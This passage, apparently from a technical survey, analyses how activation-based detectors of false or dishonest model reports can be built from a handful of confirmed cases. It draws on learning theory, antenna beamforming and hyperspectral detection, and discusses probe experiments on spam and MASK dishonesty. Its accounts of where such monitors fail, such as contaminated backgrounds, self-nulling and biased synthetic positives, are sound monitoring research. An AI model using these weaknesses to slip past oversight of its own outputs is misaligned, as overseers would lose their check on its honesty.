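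The random-draw assumption is harder to satisfy, because people tend to confirm the false reports that are easiest to notice. Suppose they confirm long false reports twice as often as short ones. The classifier then ranks reports by the chance that they are false multiplied by the chance that they are confirmed if false. A long report with a 50% chance of being false ranks above a short one with a 90% chance. A larger sample collected in the same way would not correct the order.

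### How many examples the guarantees require

Mansouri and Ben-David worked out how many examples guarantee a low error when the share of positives in the unlabelled data is unknown. Their bounds depend on the VC dimension $d$, the tolerated error $\varepsilon$, and how the positives were collected. The table lists their results and earlier ones they cite, without constants and logarithms. In the second row, $r$ measures how uneven the collection was. If $r=0.1$, every kind of positive appears in the sample at least a tenth as often as it would if positives were collected at random.

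| Assumptions | Positives | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect rule exists, random draw | $d/\varepsilon$ | $d/\varepsilon$ |
| A perfect rule exists, uneven draw | $d/(r\varepsilon)$ | $d/\varepsilon$ |
| No perfect rule, random draw, known share | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | $d/\varepsilon^2$ |
| No perfect rule, random draw, unknown share | No number suffices | No number suffices |

In the second row, an uneven draw raises the number of examples needed by only a factor of $1/r$ because a perfect rule exists. Some boundary then puts both the long and short false reports on the correct side, and it can be found with enough examples of each kind. Without a perfect rule, the ranking stays distorted.

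The last row can be proved with an example in which every activation is identical. In one world 99% of the activations are positive, and in another 1% are. The known positives and the pool look the same in both worlds, so any program must give the same answer in both. In one of them that answer is wrong 99% of the time, while the best rule would be wrong 1% of the time. In general, no program can guarantee an error below $\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)/\min(\alpha,1-\alpha)$ times the error of the best rule, and Mansouri and Ben-David give a program that comes arbitrarily close to this factor. With 1% positives the factor is 99. This guarantee is useless for a rare concept, because a detector that labels everything negative has an error of only 1%.

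The sample sizes in the other rows are also too large to be practical. Linear detectors with a threshold have VC dimension $D+1$ in $D$ dimensions, so with 4,096 dimensions and a tolerated error of 1%, the first row gives about 410,000 positives. But these bounds cover the worst possible distribution, and activations may be much easier to learn from. How well a detector can be learned from three or five positives depends on other properties of the data.

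### What a few positives cost

Suppose the background has variance 1 in every direction, with no correlations, and that positives vary in the same way around their own mean. Suppose also that the operator knows the background mean exactly and only has to estimate the offset $s$ between the two means. The estimate from $n$ positives is $\hat s=s+e$, where $e$ is the average of the positives' deviations from their mean. Each entry of $e$ has variance $1/n$, so in $D$ dimensions the squared length of $e$ is about $D/n$. When $D$ is large, $e$ is nearly perpendicular to $s$, so $\hat s$ has a length of about $\sqrt{|s|^2+D/n}$.

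With difference of means, positives then score about $|s|^2$ higher than the background on average, and the background scores have a standard deviation equal to the length of $\hat s$. The separation is therefore about

$$\frac{|s|^2}{\sqrt{|s|^2+D/n}}.$$

With a perfect estimate it would be $|s|$. The table gives values for $D=4096$, with the AUC in brackets.

| Positives | Strong concept, $\lvert s\rvert=10$ | Weak concept, $\lvert s\rvert=3$ |
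|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 (0.86) | 0.1 (0.54) |
| 5 | 3.3 (0.99) | 0.3 (0.59) |
| 50 | 7.4 (above 0.99) | 0.9 (0.75) |
| 500 | 9.6 (above 0.99) | 2.2 (0.94) |
| Unlimited | 10 (above 0.99) | 3 (0.98) |

Five positives are more than enough to rank the strong concept, even though the separation is a third of the ideal. They are almost useless for the weak concept, although a perfect estimate would give an AUC of 0.98. When $D/n$ is much larger than $|s|^2$, halving the offset $s$ cuts the separation to a quarter.

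The formula is simplified, but part of it can be checked against the measurements of Scherbakov and colleagues, who compared directions fitted to separate sets of stories. The same reasoning predicts a cosine of $|s|^2/(|s|^2+K/n)$ between two such directions, where the constant $K$ replaces $D$ to allow for uneven variance and for noise in both directions. If the ratio of $K$ to $|s|^2$ is set from their results with eight stories on each side, the formula predicts a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, matching their result. This supports the $1/n$ scaling but provides little evidence about the assumption of equal variance.

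If the background's covariance is uneven and the operator knows it exactly, whitening turns the constrained detector into difference of means on the whitened data. The formula still holds, with $|s|$ replaced by the ideal separation $\sqrt{s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s}$. However, correcting for covariance no longer always helps. Suppose half of the 4,096 entries have variance 9, the other half have variance 1, and there are five positives.

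- If an offset of length 10 lies entirely in the quiet entries, the ideal separation is 10. The constrained detector reaches 3.3 and difference of means only 0.5.
- If an offset of length 30 lies entirely in the noisy entries, the ideal is again 10. The constrained detector still reaches 3.3, but difference of means reaches 4.4.

In the second case the correction puts extra weight on the quiet entries, where the estimated offset is all error. Shrinkage can therefore increase the separation when the offset is estimated from five positives. The size of the increase depends on where the concept lies, which the operator is unsure about.

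### Why more background does not help

In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) studied how much a concept activation vector changes when the concept examples stay fixed but new random examples are drawn for comparison. They proved that for logistic regression the variance falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. The proof assumes that the vector converges to some limit and establishes only the rate. For difference of means, the variance is the total variance of the random examples divided by $N$. Their experiments with images, tables, text and models that combine images with text roughly agreed with these results for $N$ between 10 and 300.

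The limit itself depends on the concept examples. For difference of means, a larger $N$ improves the average of the random examples but not that of the concept examples. In the setting of the formula, the expected squared error of the offset is

$$\frac{D}{n}+\frac{D}{N}.$$

With five positives and 300 random examples, this comes to $819+14$. Using a million random examples would shrink the second term to 0.004 but leave the first unchanged, so the total error would fall by less than 2%.

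If two operators share a background of a million activations but have different sets of five confirmed cases, resampling the background would hardly change either operator's direction. Yet with $|s|=10$, the cosine between the two directions would be about 0.11. The repeated fits that Kim and colleagues recommended would not reveal this difference either, because they replace the random pictures but keep the same concept pictures.

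Knowing roughly where the offset lies would help a lot more. If the operator knew that it lay within a particular set of 50 dimensions, $D$ in the formula would drop from 4,096 to 50, and five positives would give a separation of 9.5. The operator cannot identify those dimensions from the background when positives are very rare, but might be able to from labelled examples of related concepts.

### When the pool and the positives come from different times

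The results so far assume that the pool matches the inputs the detector will meet. In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) draw the positives from current data but allow the pool to come from a different distribution, as long as nothing common in the current data is too rare in the pool. If a perfect rule exists, every class with finite VC dimension remains learnable. However, if some customers make up 10% of current use but only 1% of the pool, the general bound on the number of examples rises a hundredfold. The simple method of accepting as few unlabelled inputs as possible can also fail, so they replace it with a more cautious procedure.

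That result is useful when the positives are new and the unlabelled pool is old. The reverse case, with old positives and a new pool, is more common and much harder. Mansouri and Ben-David show that if the positives come from a different distribution, the number of examples may need to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when the labelling rule stays the same. This is also a worst-case bound over distributions.

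An operator with no positives could compare the old background with the new pool and look for whatever has appeared. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) gives two conditions under which this can identify a new class while the background is shifting. The first, *overlap*, is that every kind of ordinary activation in the new pool could already occur in the old background. The second, *separability*, is that some available rule distinguishes the new class from ordinary activations without error. If both hold, the new class is the only thing in the new pool that could not have come from the old background, so with unlimited data, a flexible enough classifier trained to tell the old background from the new pool would find it.

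With limited data or a simple classifier, the same approach can fail badly. Suppose both entries have variance 1 and the old background is centred at $(0,0)$. In the new pool, 95% of reports are honest and centred at $(1,0)$, and 5% are false and centred at $(0,3)$. The difference between the new mean and the old is $(0.95,\,0.15)$, which mostly reflects the shift in honest reports. Scoring reports along this direction gives honest ones an average of 0.95 and false ones 0.45, so the AUC for detecting false reports is 0.36. Chaudhari and colleagues prove a similar result for models with more parameters than examples. When the new class is rare and the background has moved far, a classifier trained to separate old from new can have an AUC below 0.5. Under the same conditions, a rule that only keeps old activations below the threshold, without pushing them further away, has an AUC above 0.9.

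If overlap fails, even unlimited data is not enough. Suppose the new pool contains two clusters that never occurred before, at $(6,0)$ and $(0,6)$, each with 5% of the reports. One consists of honest reports in Finnish and the other of false reports, but nothing in the unlabelled data shows which is which. A detector that ranks one cluster above the other has an AUC between them of nearly 1 or nearly 0, depending on whether that order is correct. Chaudhari and colleagues prove more generally that, without their conditions, any given method does no better than chance on some problems for which a perfect rule exists. In this example, a single confirmed false report from one of the two clusters would settle the question. Identifying the cluster from one positive is much easier than estimating an offset in 4,096 dimensions from it.

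A failure of separability is harder to fix with positives. Suppose reports are either brief or detailed, and all false reports are detailed. In the old background, every report was honest and 10% were detailed. In the new pool, 20% are detailed. Customers may now be asking for more detail, with no report false. Or the honest reports may be as before and 11% of the pool false, in which case more than half of the detailed reports are false. The pool is identical in both cases. A few confirmed false reports would show that the share of false reports is above zero, but it could still be anything up to 20%. The operator would not know whether an alarm on a detailed report was nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

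## How response constraints fail in sensor arrays and remote sensing

Engineers have used the constrained minimum-variance detector on antenna arrays since around 1970, and analysts have used it to search satellite images since 1993, so both groups have had time to learn how it fails. Array engineers call the version with one constraint the Capon beamformer and the version with several the linearly constrained minimum-variance beamformer.

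Proofs about the formula apply to networks as well as antennas, but numerical results from simulations may not. The arrays discussed below have 8 or 12 antennas and the images have at most 224 colour bands, while an activation has thousands of entries. Array engineers calculate the offset, or *steering vector*, from the positions of the antennas and the direction of the signal, so its error is usually small. When the offset is instead estimated from five positives in 4,096 dimensions, an offset of length 10 has an error of length 29.

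### Positives hidden in the background

As shown earlier, unrecognised positives leave the detecting direction unchanged if the operator knows the true offset $s$ exactly. In *Effect of signal contamination in matched-filter detection of the signal*, Theiler and Foy prove the same for gas plumes in aerial images, provided the amount of gas is uncorrelated with the ground underneath. In *Nonlinear signal contamination effects for gaseous plume detection in hyperspectral imagery*, Theiler, Foy and Fraser checked this by copying an image and adding a uniform simulated plume to the copy. A filter fitted to both images together, with gas in half the pixels, worked exactly as well as one fitted to clean pixels.

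An error in the offset removes this protection. Suppose the covariance within each group is the identity, the true offset is $(3,0)$, the operator's estimate is $(3,1)$, and half the pool is false. A clean background would give weights in the ratio 3 to 1 and a separation of 2.85. The false reports raise the pool's variance in the first entry to $1+\tfrac14\cdot 9=3.25$, which changes the ratio to 0.92 to 1 and reduces the separation to 2.03. The estimated offset still scores 1, but much of that score comes from the second entry, where the estimate is entirely error. Real false reports score only 0.73 on average. Array engineers call this *self-nulling* because the detector suppresses the signal it should preserve.

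To see how bad this can get, whiten the data and write the estimate as $s+e$, with the error $e$ perpendicular to $s$. If a share $q$ of the pool is positive, then

$$w\;\propto\;\frac{s}{1+q(1-q)|s|^2}+e.$$

The hidden positives shrink the useful part of the weights, especially for stronger concepts, but don't change the error. A pool in which half the reports are false is an extreme case, but a much smaller share does damage when the error vector is long, as it is with few positives. The table uses the earlier setting of five positives, 4,096 dimensions and an offset of length 10.

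| Share of the pool that is false | Separation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.67 |

A larger pool with the same share of false reports would not help. Difference of means on the same whitened data would stay at 3.3 throughout, because it does not use the pool's covariance.

Theiler and Foy also studied what happens when the offset is exact but the signal is correlated with the background. They added a simulated plume of nitrogen dioxide to a real aerial image, where it lay over some kinds of ground more than others. Fitting the filter to the contaminated image cut the signal-to-clutter ratio, which is the square of the separation, by a factor of 12. When they shuffled the pixels before adding the plume, which removed most of the correlation and kept everything else the same, the loss was only about 30%.

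Contamination can do harm if the operator estimates the offset from matched pairs, as Sadhu and colleagues did with texts that kept or broke a rule. Suppose falsehood itself shifts activations by $(3,0)$, but false reports also tend to be longer, which adds 1 to the second entry. Matched pairs of equal length give the offset $(3,0)$. The separation is then 3 with a clean background, but 2.06 when half the background reports are false. In the contaminated case the weights are in the ratio 5 to $-3$, so the detector gives longer reports lower scores even though false reports tend to be longer. An offset estimated from a random sample of real false reports would include the difference in length, and the contamination would be harmless again.

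Each extra amount of gas absorbs less light than the one before, so a dense plume changes the spectrum in a different direction from a thin one. Theiler and colleagues found that this made contamination harmful even without any correlation, and that beyond a certain density, more gas made the plume harder to detect. In one image, the contaminated filter detected the plume's thin edges but missed its dense centre. If a network represents blatant falsehoods along a different direction from mild ones, the operator could similarly miss the worst cases, though the physics of gas is not evidence that networks do this.

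The remedy is to clean the background. *Fast and Accurate Retrieval of Methane Concentration from Imaging Spectrometer Data* (2020) describes an iterative method that re-estimates the background so that the gas stays out of its covariance. The operator could do something similar by fitting a detector, dropping the top-scoring 3% of the pool, and refitting. In the 1% row of the table, that 3% would contain about 40% of the false reports, and the refitted detector would have a separation of a little over 2. Further rounds would remove more false reports. This method also drops some honest reports, but that does little harm. If the background is clean and normally distributed, dropping its top-scoring reports changes the covariance only along the estimated offset, so the refitted direction stays the same.

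### Too few background samples

Contamination does harm even when the offset is exact, because its effect cancels only if the covariance is exact too. *Robust Adaptive Beamforming Based on Steering Vector Estimation via Semidefinite Programming Relaxation* (2010) notes that signal in the training data can make a beamformer improve much more slowly as data is added. This is probably because, in a small sample, the false reports differ from the honest ones by chance, for example in length, and these differences act like the correlation in the plume experiment.

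A clean background can also be too small. *Low-Complexity Robust Adaptive Beamforming Algorithms Based on Shrinkage for Mismatch Estimation* (2015) notes two weaknesses of a beamformer fitted to a sample covariance, which are that it needs many measurements and is sensitive to errors in the steering vector. For normally distributed data, a detector fitted to $N$ background activations in $D$ dimensions keeps on average about $1-D/N$ of the squared separation that the exact covariance would give. In 4,096 dimensions, a separation of 10 falls to 1.6 with 4,200 activations, 7.1 with 8,192, and 9.98 with a million.

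This happens because a sample exaggerates differences in variance. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and $N=2D$, the estimated variances run from about 0.09 to 2.9. Inverting the estimated covariance matrix then gives the direction with the lowest estimated variance 34 times the weight of the one with the highest, although their true variances are equal. The detector therefore meets its response constraint by relying on directions that had low variance in the sample only by chance and will have higher variance in new data.

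This also makes the threshold wrong. With $N=2D$, the standard deviation of the scores on the fitting sample is half that on new activations. A threshold set on that sample for a 1% false-positive rate would give about 12% on new activations. The operator can avoid this by setting the threshold on background activations not used for fitting.

Shrinkage treats the unstable inverse directly. Adding $\lambda$ to every variance matters little where the variance is large, but it stops the inverse from trusting a direction whose estimated variance is close to zero. Wang, Dai and Li (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Adaptive Beamforming*, show that it is also the best protection against a certain kind of worst case. Suppose the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$ may be wrong by any matrix whose entries have squares summing to at most $\varepsilon^2$. The worst such error raises the background variance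 from $w^\top\hat\Sigma w$ to

$$w^\top\hat\Sigma w+\varepsilon|w|^2=w^\top(\hat\Sigma+\varepsilon I)\,w,$$

so guarding against it means adding $\varepsilon$ to the diagonal. They extend the argument to two other repairs. One raises every variance below a set fraction of the largest to that level. The other mixes the estimate with a covariance known beforehand, which for the operator could come from an older and larger pool.

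The theory does not give a value for $\varepsilon$, and Wang and colleagues say trial and error is still the best way to tune it in practice, because a value that is good by one criterion may be poor by another. The operator can at least do this without using up any positives, by choosing the value that gives the lowest variance on held-out background while the estimated offset still scores 1. The robust filter in *Fast and Accurate Retrieval of Methane Concentration from Imaging Spectrometer Data* also relies on a search through many shrinkage values. But such a search accounts only for errors in the covariance. A poor estimate of the offset may call for more shrinkage, and the operator cannot determine how much from held-out background.

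In simulations with 12 antennas, Madani and colleagues found that the ratio of signal to interference plus noise rose quickly between 10 and about 50 measurements, then slowly up to 100. The slower rise is expected, because the formula predicts that about three quarters of the squared separation already remains at 50 measurements.

Even an operator with a million activations can still face this problem, for two reasons. First, tokens from the same conversation resemble one another, so a million of them may hold only as much information about the covariance as a far smaller independent sample. Second, the operator may want separate covariances for different kinds of customer, which leaves less data for each. A similar choice arose in the methane work, because the instrument's individual sensors behave slightly differently. Modelling the sensors in smaller groups describes each one more accurately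 but leaves less data per group. Splitting a million activations into 100 groups of 10,000 would reduce the separation within each group to 77% of its ideal value.

### Constraints that conflict

Array engineers sometimes add constraints to protect a beamformer against a wrong steering vector. Wang and colleagues list this among the defences, since several constraints can hold the response steady over a range of directions. *A Unified Dual Framework for Sparse-Array Near-Field Beam Focusing* (He, Zhang and Chin, 2026) shows that this approach can fail badly when the constraints are nearly parallel and require different responses.

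In one simulation, eight satellites 600 km up focused a radio signal on an aircraft at 10 km while keeping it away from the ground below. The constraints required a response of 1 at the aircraft and 0 at chosen points on the ground. Seen from orbit, the aircraft and these points lie in almost the same direction. With one constraint, the signal-to-interference ratio was 9.0 decibels, meaning the signal had eight times the power of the average interference. The ratio fell to 6.9 decibels with three constraints and 0.8 with five. With seven or more, it was below $-10$ decibels, so the interference had more than ten times the power of the signal.

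The collapse occurs because, if the background has equal variance in every direction, forcing the response to zero along a vector removes the part of the offset that lies along it. A zero constraint along a vector at an angle $\theta$ to the offset therefore multiplies the separation by $\sin\theta$, which is 0.17 at 10 degrees. Several constraints together can remove nearly all of the offset even if none does so alone. The numerical calculation also breaks down. The matrix that the formula inverts had a condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretching factor) of about 23 with four constraints and over $10^{16}$ with seven, which is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic to invert the matrix accurately.

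The operator's closest parallel is to write an honest version of each false report and require the false report to score 1 and the honest one to score 0. If the two reports' activations hardly differ, the weights must be very large to make their scores differ by 1, and large weights also amplify the background.

Requiring every confirmed false report to score 1 is much safer in high dimensions than the earlier two-entry example suggests. There, two constraints in two dimensions left no freedom at all. Suppose instead that $n$ positives vary independently around their mean in the same way as the background, and that the operator knows the background covariance. In $D$ dimensions, a constraint on each positive then multiplies the separation by about

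$$\sqrt{1-n/D}$$

compared with a single constraint on their average. With five positives in 4,096 dimensions this factor is 0.999, and with 500 it is still 0.94. The satellites had only eight weights between them, so seven constraints used up nearly all of their freedom. Near-copies of the same false report could still make the inversion unstable, and averaging the positives avoids that risk at no cost.

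He and colleagues also tried a softer constraint. They limited the field's strength over the whole strip of ground, instead of forcing it to zero at particular points, and traded this limit off against the signal at the aircraft. The ratio returned to 9.1 decibels, practically the theoretical maximum for eight satellites. So requiring exact zeros had caused the loss, and the ground could be protected while keeping a good signal. An operator with honest near-copies could likewise require them to score below some limit.

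### Filters that skip the centring

Constrained energy minimisation does not subtract the background mean $m$, so it minimises the average squared score instead of the variance. The average positive lies at $m+s$, and some algebra gives the detecting direction as

$$w\;\propto\;\Sigma^{-1}s+\frac{1-m^\top\Sigma^{-1}s}{1+m^\top\Sigma^{-1}m}\,\Sigma^{-1}m.$$

The first term is the centred detector, or matched filter. The second is an unwanted component that depends on the background mean. For example, if $\Sigma=I$, the background mean is $(2,0)$ and the positive mean is $(2,1)$, then the offset is $(0,1)$, so the first entry contains no information about the concept. The centred filter gives that entry zero weight and has a separation of 1. The uncentred filter has weights $(0.4,1)$ and a separation of 0.93.

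Geng, Ji and colleagues (2016) claim to prove, in *MF is always superior to CEM*, that the centred filter always outperforms the uncentred one. They start from an earlier theorem that adding a colour band lowers the uncentred filter's average squared output, as long as the band is not a combination of the existing ones. They then add a band that equals 1 in every pixel and show that the uncentred filter's weights on the original bands become parallel to those of the centred filter.

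Average squared output, where lower counts as better, is a poor measure of detection. Adding a band that is the same everywhere improves it, although such a band cannot help to tell a target from its background. The paper calls this a paradox and blames the energy criterion. In the example above, with the positive mean scoring 1, the average squared output is 0.56 for the uncentred filter and 1 for the centred one, so the measure favours the worse detector. Adding the constant band lowers the figure to 0.5 without changing how the centred filter ranks the activations.

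The conclusion is still right, but for a different reason, which is that the centred filter is Fisher's discriminant and has the highest separation possible for a linear detector when the covariance and offset are exact. In a follow-up paper, *The basic equation for target detection in remote sensing*, Geng, Ji and Zhao (2017) looked for the coordinate origin that minimises the average squared output. They found infinitely many, all of which lead to the centred filter's direction. In the notation here, the uncentred filter already has that direction if $m^\top\Sigma^{-1}s=1$, which is exactly when the stray component vanishes. When the covariance and offset are estimated, the centred filter is not guaranteed to be best, since a stray component could happen to cancel an error in the offset.

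How much centring matters depends on the data. On synthetic images with three bands, Geng and colleagues found a squared correlation of only 0.18 between the outputs of the centred and uncentred filters. On a real 64-band image of the city of Xi'an it was 0.993, and both filters detected the single target well. The formula suggests that the number of bands may explain the difference. When the background mean is large, the uncentred filter loses roughly the part of the whitened offset that lies along the whitened mean. That part may be most of the offset in three dimensions, but it is usually small in thousands. Centring is still sensible for a network's activations, because a concept could lie along their mean and subtracting it has no downside.

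Detection formulas often assume that the background mean is known, but it has to be estimated. *Adaptive non-Zero Mean Gaussian Detection and Application to Hyperspectral Imaging* (Frontera-Pons, Pascal and Ovarlez, 2014) derives how false-alarm rates change when the mean is estimated from the same data as the covariance. With a million activations the correction is negligible, but it could matter for an operator who re-estimates the background from each day's traffic.

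### Making the response hold for many offsets

The ordinary constraint fixes the response to one estimated offset $\hat s$, which is certainly wrong to some degree. A robust version requires a response of at least 1 to every offset within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the estimate:

$$w^\top(\hat s+\delta)\ge 1\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }|\delta|\le\varepsilon.$$

The worst error points directly against $w$ and lowers the response by $\varepsilon|w|$, so all these conditions reduce to one, $w^\top\hat s-\varepsilon|w|\ge 1$. Minimising the background variance under this condition again gives a shrinkage solution, $w\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat s$, where $\lambda$ grows with $\varepsilon$. Wang and colleagues note that several defences against a wrong steering vector are the same adjustment that stabilises a covariance estimated from too little data.

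In the self-nulling example, the estimate $(3,1)$ missed the true offset by a distance of 1. Setting $\varepsilon=1$ gives $\lambda=1.25$ and raises the separation from 2.03 to 2.50, below the 2.85 possible with a clean background. Another approach reconstructs the covariance as it would be without the signal. *Worst-Case and Covariance-Reconstruction Robust Adaptive Beamforming* (2026) treats this approach and the worst-case approach as equivalent and uses the same mismatch model for both.

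The robust constraint reduces separation when the estimated offset was already correct. In the earlier example with variances 9 and 1 and an offset of $(1,1)$, shrinkage with $\lambda=5$ cut the separation from 1.05 to 0.88. The robust constraint gives this value of $\lambda$ when it allows for errors of length up to 0.91 in an offset of length 1.41. It guarantees the response for those errors, but it does not guarantee detection. If the true offset becomes $(1,0)$, the error has length 1, just outside the guarantee, and false reports still score 0.97 on average. But the constraint has made the weights so large that background scores have a standard deviation of 3.7, so the separation is only 0.26.

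With few positives in high dimensions, the robust constraint also leaves little choice of direction. It can hold only if the cosine of the angle between the detecting direction $w$ and the estimated offset $\hat s$ is above $\varepsilon/|\hat s|$. For example, with five positives, an average variance of 1 and a true offset of length 10, the estimate has length 30.3 and an error of about 28.6. To cover an error that large, $w$ must be within 19 degrees of $\hat s$, which keeps it close to the difference of means whatever the background covariance is.

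Guarding against every error of a given length is too cautious if some errors are more likely than others. Madani and colleagues instead require the response to reach 1 with a set probability, such as 90%. The constraint then subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of $w^\top\delta$. In their formulas, which use the complex numbers of radio signals, the multiple for 90% is 1.5 if the errors are normal and 3.2 if only their mean and covariance are known. For 99%, the multiples are 2.1 and 10, so the multiple rises much more when only the mean and covariance are known. A third version uses a sample of past errors and allows for distributions close to that sample.

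In a test on the 12-antenna array, with four wanted signals and three sources of interference, the ordinary beamformer met its response constraints in only about half of 1,000 new cases. The robust ones, designed for a 90% success rate, came close to 100%. This contrast is less impressive than it looks, because if errors push the response up as often as down, a response set to exactly 1 will fall short about half the time. Multiplying all the weights by a constant above 1 would raise the success rate without improving detection.

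The ratio of signal to interference and noise is better evidence, because rescaling cannot change it. All the designs did about equally well with weak signals, but the robust ones did better than the others as the signals grew stronger. Self-nulling should produce this pattern, since the measurements used for fitting contained the signals. The robust designs kept a ratio of about 16 decibels over a wide range of required probabilities, and it fell noticeably only as the probability approached 1. The version based on past errors worked well with as few as 25 of them, though allowing for distributions too far from the sample reduced the ratio.

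Copying this design requires a model of the errors in the offset, most of which come from averaging only a few positives. If positives vary as the background does, the error $\delta$ in the average of $n$ positives has covariance $\Sigma/n$, and $w^\top\delta$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w/n}$. This is proportional to the background standard deviation, which the detector already minimises. With a clean background, the robust constraint therefore lengthens the weight vector without changing its direction or the ranking. With a contaminated pool, the constraint changes the direction and reduces self-nulling.

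An array engineer can do better than this because physics limits where the true steering vector can lie. The beamformer in *Robust Adaptive Beamforming Based on Steering Vector Estimation via Semidefinite Programming Relaxation* uses a known sector of directions that contains the signal. With 30 measurements, it outperformed the other methods in the comparison, even when all of them had the exact steering vector. When the signal's path distorted the steering vector, it also outperformed a method that corrects the steering vector using only the measured data, which the paper attributes to knowing the sector. An operator looking for false reports in a neural network's activations has no comparable geometry for identifying the sector that contains them.

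## Experiments with few positives and a fixed background

In the experiment closest to the operator's problem, Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam detectors on one to ten spam emails and 1,750 legitimate ones, then compared them with detectors trained on equal numbers of each. They did the same for dishonest answers, using 340 honest answers as negatives.

### What extra negatives add

The spam detectors use activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9b, a Google language model, and the honesty detectors use activations from layer 50 of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The dishonest answers came from MASK, a benchmark that pairs neutral factual questions with prompts that pressure a model to answer falsely. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the questions that the model answered correctly before it was pressured, so that a false answer was dishonest and not just mistaken. They also kept only the emails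 that Gemma classified correctly when asked, which makes the spam task easier than a real one because it leaves out the emails that Gemma got wrong.

They tried 13 kinds of detector, most of them linear, and repeated each fit ten times with different random splits of the data. For the five detectors with the highest AUC at one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised AUC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

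The earlier formula for the squared error of difference of means, $D/n+D/N$ for $n$ positives and $N$ negatives, predicts this pattern. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the squared error is $2D/n$. Adding unlimited negatives halves it to $D/n$, as would doubling both the positives and the negatives. The table gives the predicted AUCs for the strong concept used earlier, which has an offset of length 10 in 4,096 dimensions.

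| Positives | Balanced set | 1,750 negatives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.781 | 0.862 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.955 | 0.990 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 50 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.000 |

The agreement is partly luck, since the length of 10 was arbitrary and most of the 13 detectors did not use difference of means. But the table suggests why the gain disappears. With 50 positives, a strong concept is already ranked almost perfectly, so halving the error makes no visible difference. A weaker concept would probably keep benefiting past that point.

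Recall at a 1% false-positive rate followed the same pattern only for spam, where the gain fell from 9.3 percentage points with one to ten positives to 1.5 points with 50 to 150. For honesty, the gain rose from 3.4 points to 4.1. Extra negatives may therefore still be useful after the AUC has stopped improving.

Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam test on several sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. Detectors on the larger models usually did better with the same few positives, though not at every step up in size.

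The advantage of extra negatives did not clearly carry over to other data. When the detectors trained on emails were tested on detecting spam in text messages, the extra legitimate emails raised AUC by 0.012 with one to ten positives but lowered recall by 3.1 points. With 50 to 150 positives, they lowered AUC by 0.011 and recall by 5.9 points. One possible reason is that 1,750 legitimate emails characterize ordinary email in detail, and some of that detail is useless or misleading for text messages.

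### If nobody had labelled the negatives

The 1,750 emails had labels, unlike the operator's pool. If 1% of them were unrecognised spam, that would be about 17 emails, more than three times the number of positives known to an operator who has five. Their effect would depend on the detector.

As shown earlier, hidden positives in the background don't change the direction found by difference of means. They do reduce the separation of the constrained minimum-variance detector, which falls from 3.3 to 1.7 with five known positives when hidden positives make up 1% of the background.

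The effect of hidden spam on a trained linear classifier is harder to predict. Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the training errors so that positives and negatives counted equally overall. With five positives, each one counts as much as 350 emails from the pool, and the 17 hidden spam emails together count only 5% as much as one known positive. They could still matter, because an activation in this model has 3,584 entries, and with only 1,755 emails a linear classifier can usually fit any set of labels exactly. It could then separate the five known spam emails from the 17 hidden ones by using whatever is peculiar to those five. Stronger regularisation would make this less likely. Leaving some spam unlabelled in the large set would be an easy way to test for the problem.

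### Synthetic positives

When positives are scarce, a language model can write more. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked it for realistic new ones that differed in structure. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUC of the five best detectors by 0.026 and their recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Tripling the number of positives worked best on average across all 13 detectors.

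Performance fell when they multiplied the positives by 10 or 20, especially from a very small start. The likely reason is that generated emails share a style that real spam lacks. Suppose that the generated emails vary as much as real spam does, but that their mean is off by a vector of length $b$. If an operator multiplies $n$ real positives by a factor $u$, the squared error of the average is about

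$$\frac{D}{un}+\left(\frac{u-1}{u}\right)^2b^2.$$

The first term shrinks as the set grows, while the second rises towards $b^2$. With $D=4096$, five real positives and an illustrative, made-up value of $b=30$, the error is 819 without synthetic emails. It falls to 635 when synthetic emails double the size of the set, but rises to 811 when they make it ten times as large and 853 when they make it twenty times as large. Generating more emails cannot remove a bias that they all share.

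The detectors that compare an activation with the average positive and the average negative got worse than the others when there were too many synthetic emails, as this reasoning would suggest. The exception was a group of classifiers that kept improving even with 20 times as many positives, for reasons that are unclear. These classifiers use the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of many thousands of learned directions.

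Tyagi and Heimersheim read the generated emails and found that some were very similar to one another. They also point out that spam is an easy concept, and that a model may struggle to write varied examples of misconduct that it barely understands. An operator can compare the synthetic false reports with the three real ones, but three are too few to reveal a shared bias unless it is large.

### Regularisation and the stability of the direction

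Most linear classifiers have a setting that limits the size of the weights, and with few examples this setting can change the direction a lot. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed it in advance in their main comparisons, because an operator with a handful of positives has too few to set some aside for tuning. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the case where tuning is possible. They used logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}|w|^2$ to the training error, and chose the penalty strength $\lambda$ by accuracy on labelled validation examples.

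Logistic regression needs some penalty on the size of its weights here. In 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset, a hyperplane separated the training examples perfectly. In those cases, logistic regression without a penalty has no solution, because scaling up the weights that separate the examples always reduces the training loss.

Their method is closer to the constrained minimum-variance detector than it looks. They first divide each entry of the activation by its standard deviation, then fit the classifier, and finally divide each weight by the same standard deviation to return to the original scale. When $\lambda$ is very large, the fitted weights are proportional to the difference between the two rescaled means. After the final step, each weight is therefore proportional to

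$$\frac{\text{offset in that entry}}{\text{variance of that entry}},$$

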